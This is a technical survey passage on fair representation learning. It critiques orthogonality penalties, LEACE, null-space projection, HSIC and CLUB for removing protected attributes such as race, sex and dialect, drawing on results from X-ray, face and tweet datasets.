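Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) prove in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that no representation independent of the attribute can be both effective and harmless if the training and test data follow the same distribution. They call such a representation effective if ordinary training would have encoded the attribute, and harmless if it keeps everything in the input that helps predict the label. They assume that ordinary training encodes the attribute only when it helps with the task. The representation can therefore be effective only if the attribute helps in the training data, and harmless only if it does not help in the test data.

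The assumption is idealised. The research on overlearning found that networks also encode attributes that are useless for their task, and removing them need not hurt accuracy. But the result is a good reason to check how researchers built their test set before attributing higher accuracy to the penalty.

### Chest X-rays with three protected attributes

Deng and colleagues used orthogonality to protect race, sex and age together in a network that detects fluid around the lungs. They trained the shared encoder against a frozen attribute encoder, using two penalties they call column-space and row-space orthogonality.

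Let $Z_T$ and $Z_A$ be the tables of shared and private representations, with one column per patient and one row per feature. Each patient has $d = 128$ features in each table. Let the columns of $S$ be the three strongest directions in the private representation, and let $z_i$ be the shared vector of patient $i$. The column-space penalty is

$$L_{\text{col}} = \sum_i \frac{\lVert S^\top z_i\rVert^2}{\lVert z_i\rVert^2}.$$

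Each term is the share of the squared length of the patient's vector that lies in the reserved directions. If only the first coordinate were reserved, the vector (3, 4) would contribute 9/25, or 0.36.

Deng and colleagues' objection to angle penalties, about mismatched coordinates, applies here too. If the private vector records sex in its first coordinate and the shared vector records it in its second, the penalty can be zero even though both vectors reveal sex. Only 3 of 128 directions are reserved, so the shared encoder has many others in which to record sex.

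The row-space penalty compares features across patients, as the original difference loss does:

$$L_{\text{row}} = \frac{1}{d^2}\sum_{i,j}\big[(t_i-\mu_T)(a_j-\mu_A)^\top\big]^2.$$

Here $t_i$ contains the values of one shared feature across all patients, and $a_j$ contains those of one private feature. The penalty would detect the duplicated record of sex if $\mu_T$ and $\mu_A$ were each feature's average over patients, but the printed formula averages over features instead. If every shared feature equalled the patient's sex, subtracting that average would leave only zeros, so the penalty would be zero even though every shared feature revealed sex.

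Deng and colleagues tested the method on CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The disease was about equally common across race and sex groups in the original data, so they removed patients until its frequency differed by about 12 points for each attribute. They then compared all eight combinations of race, sex and age. Their joint gap is the largest difference between any two of these subgroups in either the true-positive or the true-negative rate:

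| Method | AUROC | Joint gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.863 | 22.4 points |
| Fixed orthogonal means, the method of Sarhan and colleagues | 0.856 | 17.7 points |
| Adversary | 0.854 | 13.0 points |
| Both orthogonality penalties | 0.858 | 10.7 points |

The orthogonality penalties reduced the joint gap most, with little loss of accuracy. The adversary achieved about four-fifths of that reduction, much as a single adversary did for the tweets, and left a slightly smaller gap on race alone (2.7 points against 3.3). Every method scored below standard training. This fits the result of Jones and colleagues, because the test patients came from the same skewed data as the training patients.

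Deng and colleagues report that fairness worsened by 2.4 points when they removed the column-space penalty and by 1.8 points when they removed the row-space penalty. Both penalties therefore seem to improve fairness in practice, whatever the problems with their formulas. But the researchers didn't train an attacker to predict race, sex or age from the representations, so these results don't show whether those attributes became harder to recover.

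### Putting the attributes back

*FairREAD* starts from the same two penalties. It tries to remove traces of the protected attributes from the image, where they may be mixed up with misleading cues, but then supplies the recorded attributes separately. The paper argues that some diseases are more common, or look different, at certain ages or in one sex, so a network without this information may diagnose worse.

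A small network turns the patient's recorded race, sex and age into scaling factors and shifts. The system compresses a copy of the image representation, applies these factors and shifts, expands the result and multiplies it by the original representation. An adversary trains alongside this second stage to stop the image encoder from relearning the attributes. The final predictions can depend on the attributes by design, so leakage from the fused representation would not be a failure.

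Over four chest conditions, the full method had an average AUROC of 0.839, compared with 0.819 for standard training and 0.788 for the method of Deng and colleagues, which uses orthogonality without restoring the attributes. The average equalised-odds gaps were 12.9, 16.8 and 16.2 points respectively. In this evaluation, Deng and colleagues' method was hardly fairer than standard training and ranked patients less accurately. The full method's higher AUROC may come from the extra information, since the standard network did not receive the patient's recorded attributes.

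The choice of cut-offs mattered even more. All the methods used a separate cut-off for each subgroup, chosen to bring that subgroup's true-positive and true-negative rates close together. With a single cut-off of 0.5, the researchers' own system had an average gap of 37.7 points. With another common rule for choosing cut-offs, its average gap was 17.6 points, slightly larger than the gap for standard training with the first rule.

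The ablations test the cut-offs and the adversary but not the orthogonality penalties. For fractures, turning off the adversary raised accuracy and worsened fairness. It is also unclear exactly which penalties the system used, because *FairREAD* prints them with rows and columns swapped. As printed, the column-space penalty compares each shared feature with the main patterns of the private features across patients. This would fix the penalty's problem with mismatched coordinates, but the swap may only be a notation error.

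Results on X-rays from another collection, MIMIC-CXR, are more favourable to orthogonality. For fluid around the lungs, the method of Deng and colleagues reduced the gap from 30.4 to 19.3 points and raised accuracy from 77.3% to 81.3%. On CheXpert, it reduced the gap only from 7.9 to 7.1 points. The larger benefit on new data would fit with the penalties removing cues that were reliable only in the training data. However, the comparison covers a single disease, and the published results don't include the spread across runs.

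### Noise on the private representation

Besides its orthogonality penalties and the noise on its private representation, the face classifier of Tang and colleagues has a fairness loss on the difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. This loss acts directly on the predictions and needs no second representation. The table sets the orthogonality step described earlier beside the other steps of their ablation:

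| Version | Smile: accuracy | Smile: true-positive-rate gap | Big nose: accuracy | Big nose: true-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.6% | 6.9 | 81.2% | 26.4 |
| Fairness loss only | 91.4% | 1.1 | 80.7% | 11.6 |
| With a private representation | 92.2% | 5.8 | 83.0% | 12.2 |
| With orthogonality penalties | 92.5% | 4.4 | 83.2% | 13.5 |
| With noise, the full method | 93.1% | 0.7 | 83.4% | 17.3 |

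The fairness loss alone produced most of the gain in fairness. The other components mainly recovered accuracy, and for big noses they reversed part of that gain. Each row uses the settings with the highest task accuracy for that version, which may favour less fair settings, so the table exaggerates some of the differences. Still, it provides no evidence that the full method's fairness comes from the orthogonality penalties.

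Attacks on the finished smile classifier recovered gender from the private representation with 99.0% accuracy before the noise and 51.7% after it. They reached 68.3% from the shared representation, although the paper's discussion gives a figure of about 80%. They reached only 52.1% from the two representations together, with noise on the private one.

That last figure can't be a fair measure of how much protected information remains. The combined representation contains the shared one, so an attacker could ignore the noisy half and still reach 68.3%. Attackers with up to ten hidden layers did no better than 52.4%, so a larger network does not automatically overcome a training problem.

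The noise protects only against an attacker who sees a single noisy copy of the private representation. When Tang and colleagues averaged 50 noisy copies for each photo, the attacker's accuracy rose to 92.5%. The true-positive-rate gap is 0.7 points, but the shared representation still reveals gender fairly often, and the private one reveals it almost completely once the noise is averaged out.

### Orthogonal adapter weights

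Kamalaruban and colleagues penalised overlap between the weights of two adapters, one trained for the task and one trained to recognise gender. They compared this with standard adapter training on four face-recognition tasks, using three runs for each. All other losses were the same in both versions, so the comparison isolates the effect of the penalty.

| Task | True-positive-rate gap, standard | True-positive-rate gap, with overlap penalty |
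|---|---|---|
| Over 40 or not | 7.0 | 7.6 |
| Bald | 43.3 | 1.7 |
| Smiling | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Wearing a hat | 2.8 | 1.2 |

The gap shrank greatly only for baldness, where the standard network's gap also varied widely (standard deviation 18.1 points). The published gaps and ratios imply that the network with the penalty found every bald woman in the test photos, while the standard network found about half. A perfect score in all three runs suggests that the photos included very few bald women, so the result may depend on a handful of photos. An adversary reduced the same gap to 2.5 points, but its accuracy was lower.

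The baldness task also shows how much the choice of measure matters. With the penalty, the shares of men and women labelled bald differed by only 8.5 percentage points, below the 10-point threshold that Kamalaruban and colleagues treat as a sign of bias. But the ratio of the women's share to the men's was 0.005, so the network labelled men bald about 200 times as often as women. Equal shares would hardly be a sensible goal here, since few women are bald.

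The apparent slip in the printed formula, whose target is the identity matrix $I$ instead of zero, also makes it uncertain what they tested. Their adapters had rank 4. If each matrix has perpendicular columns of length 1, as their other penalty encourages, the printed penalty is

$$\lVert A_t^\top A_s - I\rVert_F^2 = \lVert A_t^\top A_s\rVert_F^2 - 2\operatorname{tr}(A_t^\top A_s) + 4 .$$

This equals 4 when the two adapters are fully orthogonal and 0 when they are identical. If the program followed the formula, it pulled the task adapter towards the gender adapter, and the improvement in baldness recognition would be evidence for aligning them. If the $I$ is only a printing error, the results are modest evidence for the intended penalty. The experiment did not test the resulting representations with attackers, so it does not measure leakage in either case.

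### Leakage without reliance

High leakage does not prove that a classifier uses the attribute. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) compared networks that had learned to use an attribute as a shortcut with networks trained on balanced data. For one task, recognising blond hair, the skewed training set had photos of 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. The balanced set had 2,500 photos from each of these four groups, except for blond men, of whom there were fewer.

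The skewed networks clearly relied on cues related to gender. One of them was right about only 21% of the photos in its worst combination of gender and hair colour, and the balanced networks did substantially better. Logistic regression nevertheless recovered gender or sex almost equally well from most pairs of networks:

| Task and network | AUROC for the attribute, skewed training | AUROC for the attribute, balanced training |
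|---|---|---|
| Blond hair, ResNet50 | 0.982 | 0.972 |
| Blond hair, InceptionV3 | 0.944 | 0.942 |
| Fluid around the lungs, ResNet50 | 0.924 | 0.909 |
| Fluid around the lungs, InceptionV3 | 0.877 | 0.758 |
| Alzheimer's disease, ResNet50 | 0.793 | 0.756 |

Only one pair differs much. From the leakage alone, an auditor could not have told which of the two hair classifiers used gender as a shortcut.

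Achara and colleagues also removed the direction that the attacker used to predict the attribute. This hardly changed the predictions of either kind of network, even though the skewed networks depended on the shortcut. The researchers suggest that this reliance was spread over many features instead of a single linear direction. A penalty that removes only linear traces could therefore leave such a shortcut in place.

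Their own method, OSCAR, looks for shortcuts in the image instead. It ranks regions by their importance to the task network and checks whether the ranking resembles that of a network trained to recognise the attribute, beyond what the balanced network would explain. Weakening the suspect regions raised the worst-group accuracy of the ResNet50 hair classifier from 21% to 75%, while randomly shifted versions of the same weights gave 21% on average. For the X-rays, where signs of sex are more spread out, worst-group accuracy rose only from 26% to 30% with one network and fell slightly with the other.

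Shen, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?*, compared leakage with the fairness of predictions across several methods, including the adversaries with a difference loss. They found no correlation between the two when classifying tweets by sentiment and people by profession. They had expected a fairly close link, because they measured both on networks trained for the same task.

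Their choice of methods probably weakened any link between leakage and fairness. Two of the methods adjust the predictions and aren't designed to hide the protected attribute, and a third, Gate, gives the classifier that attribute so that it can treat the groups more equally. The lack of correlation across these methods refutes the general assumption that a representation which hides the attribute better will give fairer predictions, though reducing leakage may still help a particular network. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023), in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models*, argue similarly that a language model's associations between groups and value-laden words can be independent of how fairly it performs.

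*Impossibility results for fair representations* shows that no representation can guarantee equalised odds for arbitrary tasks, even if it is designed with perfect knowledge of the data. Equalised odds depends on the true labels, which change with the task. One such task is predicting mood in the earlier example, where a word signals good mood more reliably in SAE than in AAE.

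## Comparison with methods that act on the attribute directly

The difference loss can remove only the traces of dialect that the private encoder has captured. If the training tweets have dialect labels, a more direct penalty replaces the private representation in the formula with the labels. The penalty is $\lVert H_c^\top s\rVert^2$, where $H_c$ is the matrix of shared representations for a batch and $s$ is the vector of centred labels. When it is zero, both dialects have the same average shared representation in that batch, regardless of what a private encoder has learned.

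This shorter penalty still misses nonlinear dependence on the attribute. Some of the direct methods below edit a finished representation to make its averages exactly equal across groups. The others replace covariance with a measure that also detects nonlinear dependence.

### Iterative null-space projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed editing representations in rounds. For the tweets, the procedure is:

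1. Train a linear classifier to predict dialect. Its score for a representation $x$ depends only on $w^\top x$, where $w$ is the vector of its weights.
2. Subtract from every representation its component along $w$, so that $x$ becomes $x - \frac{w^\top x}{w^\top w}\,w$. The classifier now gives every tweet the same score.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the edited representations and remove its direction too.
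4. Stop when a new classifier can do no better than always guessing the more common dialect.

The rounds combine into a single matrix, which works on new tweets without their dialect labels.

One round is often not enough. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers. The first averages 1 higher for AAE tweets, and the second has the same average in both groups. Within each group, the numbers follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The best linear classifier then has weights proportional to (2, −1), because the second number helps cancel noise in the first. Removing that direction changes the difference between the group averages from (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.4). A second round removes the only direction left, which reduces both numbers to zero for every tweet.

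Setting the first number to a constant would have been enough. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tests this simpler edit, which removes only the direction in which the group averages differ. On word vectors, removing that direction once gave about as much protection against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of the iterative method, and changed the nearest neighbours of random words less.

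The protection doesn't hold against nonlinear attackers. Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds on word vectors to remove gender associations. A linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%. The initial 100% is unsurprising, since they had labelled the words by their position along the direction from "she" to "he" in the same vectors.

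*Shielded Representations* (2023) replaces the linear classifier with a neural network. If $f(x)$ is the logarithm of the odds that the network gives to one group, each step changes $x$ to

$$x - \frac{f(x)}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}\,\nabla f(x).$$

For a linear $f$, this moves every vector exactly to a point where the classifier assigns both groups equal probability. For a neural network, the move is only approximate, and a differently trained network may still predict the attribute.

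### LEACE

LEACE reaches equal averages in one step and changes the representations as little as possible. For an attribute with two values, let $\delta$ be the difference between the group averages, $\mu$ the overall average and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the representation. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, the edited representation is

$$r(x) = x - \frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\,\delta .$$

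The fraction is a linear score for how typical the tweet is of one dialect, and LEACE subtracts $\delta$ times this score. In the example with two numbers and equally large groups, LEACE leaves the second number unchanged and replaces the first with its best linear estimate from the second. The mean squared change is 1.0, compared with 1.25 for setting the first number to its average.

LEACE's guarantee against linear predictors holds only on the data used to fit the edit. On new data, estimation error leaves some difference between the averages. He et al. show that, when the features are rescaled to be uncorrelated with equal variance, the squared size of this difference grows with the ratio of features to examples.

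They also tested this in practice on 85 task-attribute pairs in CelebA, with four image encoders. After LEACE, new linear attackers had an average AUROC of 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, while neural attackers reached 0.863 to 0.903.

The *LEACE* paper includes a variant for cases where the attribute of every example is known. It shifts each group so that its average equals the overall average. In the example, the mean squared change is only 0.25. But the shift depends on each example's attribute, so it can add information about the attribute to the representation. He and colleagues tested a similar correction on chest X-rays, where the attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural attacker's AUROC was 0.066 to 0.142 higher on the corrected representations than on the unedited ones. The earlier shared number $y - 0.6s$ shows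 how this can happen, since subtracting a multiple of the dialect label from a pure sentiment signal makes dialect readable.

LEACE also works when the attribute is a vector, which makes it a useful model of the difference loss. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) treats one representation as the attribute to remove from another. If the matrix of covariances between them is invertible, even if the covariances are weak, the only linear edit that makes them all zero turns the edited representation into zeros. A private representation of 300 numbers can impose 300 conditions on each shared feature, whereas a dialect label imposes only one. In joint training the private encoder can also change, so the result may be less extreme, but driving the difference loss to zero could still remove far more than dialect.

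### Linear removal that spares the task

Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, add a condition to LEACE. Their method, SPLICE (later called SPLINCE), looks for a matrix $P$ with

$$P\,\operatorname{Cov}(x,s)=0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad P\,\operatorname{Cov}(x,y)=\operatorname{Cov}(x,y),$$

where $s$ is the attribute and $y$ the task label. Among the matrices that satisfy both, it chooses the one that changes the representations least. No solution exists if the two covariances point in the same direction.

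The second condition matters less than it seems. Holsteg and colleagues prove that SPLICE and LEACE lead to identical predictions when a new linear classifier is trained on the edited representations without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). The predictions match because both methods remove the same directions, and an invertible linear map connects what is left. This held on the X-rays, where the scores of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009.

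SPLICE can therefore help only when the later classifier is regularised, nonlinear or frozen. Holsteg and colleagues tested the frozen case on language models that complete sentences about professions. They measured how the odds of "he" over "she" depended on a stereotype score, which is high for "plumber", and a factual score, which separates "waiter" from "waitress". They reported the factor by which one extra point on each score multiplied the odds, so a factor of 1 means no influence. In Llama 2 7B, the stereotype factor was 3.59 before editing, 0.85 after LEACE and 0.79 after SPLICE. The factual factor was 15.7 before editing, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE, so SPLICE strengthened the factual signal in this model rather than just preserving it. In Llama 3 8B, SPLICE reduced the factual factor from 19.0 to 13.4, and LEACE reduced it to 7.7.

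TC-LEACE, a method by He and colleagues, instead removes the linear difference between groups only among examples with the same task label. It uses up to two directions when the task and attribute each have two values, and it needs the task and attribute labels only for fitting. They tested it on X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand, where the task was to detect a collapsed lung and the attribute was the presence of a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without.

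| Edit | Task AUROC, linear classifier | Task AUROC, neural network | Attribute AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.907 | 0.918 | 0.870 |
| LEACE | 0.731 | 0.897 | 0.771 |
| TC-LEACE | 0.865 | 0.903 | 0.767 |

The attacker in the last column is a logistic regression or a neural network, whichever did better on validation data, and it also receives the diagnosis. By this measure, TC-LEACE leaked about as much as LEACE, but it reduced the linear classifier's performance only a quarter as much. Attackers could still predict the protected attribute after either edit. The neural network trained for the task lost little performance in either case, so much of the diagnostic information that LEACE made unavailable to linear classifiers was still present.

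TC-LEACE does not keep the averages equal over all patients, because the diagnosis itself carries information about the tube. An attacker without the diagnosis had an AUROC of 0.857 after TC-LEACE and 0.804 after LEACE. On CelebA, where most attribute pairs are only weakly associated, the benefit to the task was small and not statistically significant overall after correction for multiple tests.

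### The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion

HSIC, the kernel measure introduced earlier, detects nonlinear traces by checking whether tweets with similar representations also tend to have the same dialect. Let $K_{ij}$ be the similarity of the shared representations of tweets $i$ and $j$, and $L_{ij}$ the similarity of their dialect labels. The usual estimate of HSIC from $n$ tweets is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\operatorname{tr}(KHLH), \qquad H = I - \frac{1}{n}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top,$$

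where $\operatorname{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries and $H$ subtracts averages. If both similarities are dot products, this is the direct penalty from the start of this section apart from a constant factor.

Other similarity measures detect more kinds of dependence. The Gaussian similarity given earlier, with width $\sigma$, is a characteristic kernel, meaning that a population value of zero guarantees independence. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains the criterion as a search for two smooth functions, one of the representation and one of the attribute, that vary together.

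In the two-sign example, the AAE tweets occupy two opposite corners of a square and the SAE tweets the other two. With dot products, identical vectors score 2 and opposite ones −2, so the average similarity within a dialect is zero, the same as between dialects. Gaussian similarity is never negative, so opposite vectors don't cancel identical ones. With $\sigma = 1$, the average similarity is 0.51 within a dialect and 0.14 between dialects. HSIC is therefore positive, about 0.19 if the labels are 1 and −1 and the similarity of two labels is their product.

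The HSIC value depends on $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 10$, the same four clusters give about 0.0001, although they still reveal every tweet's dialect. Dividing the representation by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\sigma$ by ten. Unless the method fixes the scale or adjusts $\sigma$ to the data, an encoder could therefore lower an HSIC penalty by shrinking its output, much as it could with an uncorrected difference loss.

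Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, uses HSIC to edit representations in rounds. In each round, an encoder lowers the HSIC between its output and the attribute. It also raises the HSIC between its output and the original representation, the round's input and, if available, the task label. A second step finds functions of the output that vary with the information worth keeping but have zero covariance with the attribute in the kernel's feature space. These functions become the input to the next round. The use of rounds is meant to stop the encoder from discarding weak but useful signals early on.

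Obliviator was compared with null-space projection, an adversary and three other methods designed for nonlinear traces. The protected attribute was gender in a set of biographies and race, inferred from dialect, in two tweet tasks. Several nonlinear classifiers were used to predict the attribute from each representation, and the highest accuracy was reported. With the best competing method, that accuracy was 12 to 14 percentage points above chance on representations from a version of the language model BERT trained for the task, and 8 to 12 points above chance on those from the original BERT, without task labels. With Obliviator, it was close to chance in both cases.

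This is stronger evidence than a failed linear attack, but Akbari and colleagues kept editing until their attackers were near chance, so they used the same attackers to decide when to stop and to measure success. A different kind of attacker might still recover some information about the attribute. Erasure also reduced accuracy more when task labels were missing or when the attribute was correlated with the task in the data. With task labels and representations from a DeepSeek language model, fully erasing gender from the biographies lowered accuracy only mildly, so the loss depends partly on how information is arranged in the model's representations.

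Even perfect independence of the representation from the protected attribute doesn't protect people whose task label is known. An example from He and colleagues can be written with the same two signs, where $u$ is sentiment and $s$ is dialect. A representation consisting only of the product $us$ is independent of dialect, but anyone who knows the sentiment can recover the dialect exactly.

### Mutual information and its bounds

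*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) asks how much of a representation can survive if no information about the attribute remains. Let $X$ be the original representation, $A$ the attribute and $Z$ an edited version computed from $X$ alone. Perfect erasure means $I(Z;A)=0$, and it implies

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;A) + I(Z;X\mid A) = I(Z;X\mid A) \le H(X\mid A),$$

where $H(X\mid A)$ is the uncertainty about $X$ that remains once the attribute is known.

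With four AAE and four SAE tweets, all equally common and each with its own representation, $X$ contains 3 bits and the limit is 2. An edit reaches this limit by pairing each AAE tweet with an SAE tweet and outputting only the pair's number. The bound doesn't determine which tweets to pair. If three of the AAE tweets are happy but only one of the SAE tweets is, at least two pairs must contain one happy and one unhappy tweet, which the edited representation can't distinguish. The paper's results assume a finite number of possible representations with no overlap between the groups, and the limit isn't reachable for every dataset.

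Mutual information is hard to estimate from samples, so training methods often minimise an upper bound. One is the contrastive log-ratio upper bound, CLUB. A classifier $q$ estimates the probability of each dialect from the shared vector $c$, and the penalty is

$$\overline{\log q(s_i\mid c_i)} - \overline{\log q(s_j\mid c_i)} .$$

The first average uses each tweet's own dialect label, and the second pairs tweets with labels at random. The difference is large when the representation makes the true label much more likely than a random one. If $q$ gives the exact probabilities, the expected difference is at least the mutual information.

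The guarantee fails if the classifier is poor. In the two-sign example, logistic regression assigns each dialect a probability of one half everywhere, so the estimate is zero even though the representation contains one full bit about dialect. CLUB therefore shares the adversary's main weakness of removing only what a classifier trained alongside the encoder can find.

Dombrowski, Nützel and colleagues (2026), in *TraceDiffusion*, compared CLUB, gradient reversal and shorter representations on CelebA. Here the encoder had to recognise people while hiding 40 attributes, such as hair colour. They measured leakage with a separate logistic regression for each attribute, and recognition by how often the closest representation belonged to the same person. All results are for people the encoder had not seen:

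| Method | Numbers in the representation | Average attribute AUROC | Person recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 512 | 0.890 | 80.8% |
| CLUB | 512 | 0.840 | 78.4% |
| Gradient reversal | 512 | 0.640 | 1.7% |
| No penalty | 32 | 0.815 | 73.9% |
| CLUB | 32 | 0.640 | 71.8% |
| No penalty | 8 | 0.780 | 40.3% |

CLUB with a 32-number representation leaked as little as gradient reversal with 512 numbers and kept most of the recognition performance. Shortening the representation lowered the AUROC by 0.075, and CLUB lowered it by another 0.175. With 512 numbers, CLUB lowered it much less.

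The comparison may be unfair to gradient reversal, because Dombrowski and colleagues raised CLUB's weight gradually over ten passes through the data, so that the encoder could first learn to recognise people, but describe no such warm-up for the adversary. With a higher weight and more training of its classifier, CLUB also destroyed recognition, which fell to 7.6% with 32 numbers.

An AUROC of 0.640 is also well above the target of about 0.5, although some leakage is unavoidable in a representation used to recognise people. Every attacker was linear, so these figures are weak evidence of what a neural network could recover.

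### What a private representation adds

None of these experiments includes the original difference loss. The nearest comparison is in Klein and Nabi, who list results for Sarhan and colleagues' two-representation method and for KerSARL, a kernel-based adversarial method without a private representation. On the photographs with different lighting, KerSARL identified 86% of people and kept its attacker's accuracy at chance (20%), compared with 84% and 52% for the two-representation method. On CIFAR-100, KerSARL's task accuracy was nine points higher, at 80%, and neither method leaked noticeably more than the task labels alone would. On the credit records, the two-representation method leaked less, with attacker accuracy of 71% compared with 81% for KerSARL. Klein and Nabi took these figures from earlier papers, so the attackers may not have been equally strong.

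In principle, a private representation can guide removal better than a label. If it records which of the four clusters a tweet belongs to, and not just the dialect, its cross-covariance with the shared representation is no longer zero. The difference loss then detects a leak that any linear penalty using only the dialect label would miss. But training on the dialect error doesn't push the private encoder to record the cluster, and in this example removing all the overlap would leave the shared representation empty.

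A private representation also keeps the attribute available for purposes other than the task. A company could use it to estimate the dialect of unlabelled tweets and check whether its classifier labels one group positive more often, although errors in the estimates would distort the result. It can also help reconstruct the input. But linear projection can preserve this information too. LEACE subtracts a multiple of $\delta$ from each representation, and storing the multiplier separately is enough to restore the original representation exactly.

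*TraceDiffusion* describes a task for which a single number is not enough. Dombrowski and colleagues want to share synthetic images that resemble real data but no real person. Their system starts from noise computed from a real photograph, keeps the photograph's attributes and uses the identity representation to steer away from the person shown. An independent detector matched 40.3% of the images to the original person when the system left out the identity representation, and 1.3% when it steered away. For chest X-rays, steering away from the original patient also worked, but 24.3% of the images matched another patient in the training data, compared with 5.5% for real, unseen images. Dombrowski and colleagues trained the two encoders with CLUB and no difference loss, so the results support keeping a second representation, whichever penalty separates it from the first.

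The remaining argument for the difference loss is that it takes little computation, but two direct methods can take even less. For 32 tweets and two representations of 100 numbers each, the difference loss takes 320,000 multiplications for its matrix product and needs no extra classifier, unlike an adversary or CLUB. On the same batch, HSIC with dialect labels takes only about 100,000 multiplications and some exponentials, though its computation grows with the square of the batch size. The direct linear penalty takes about 3,200 multiplications. These two methods also avoid training the private encoder, which takes the most computation in the two-representation design.
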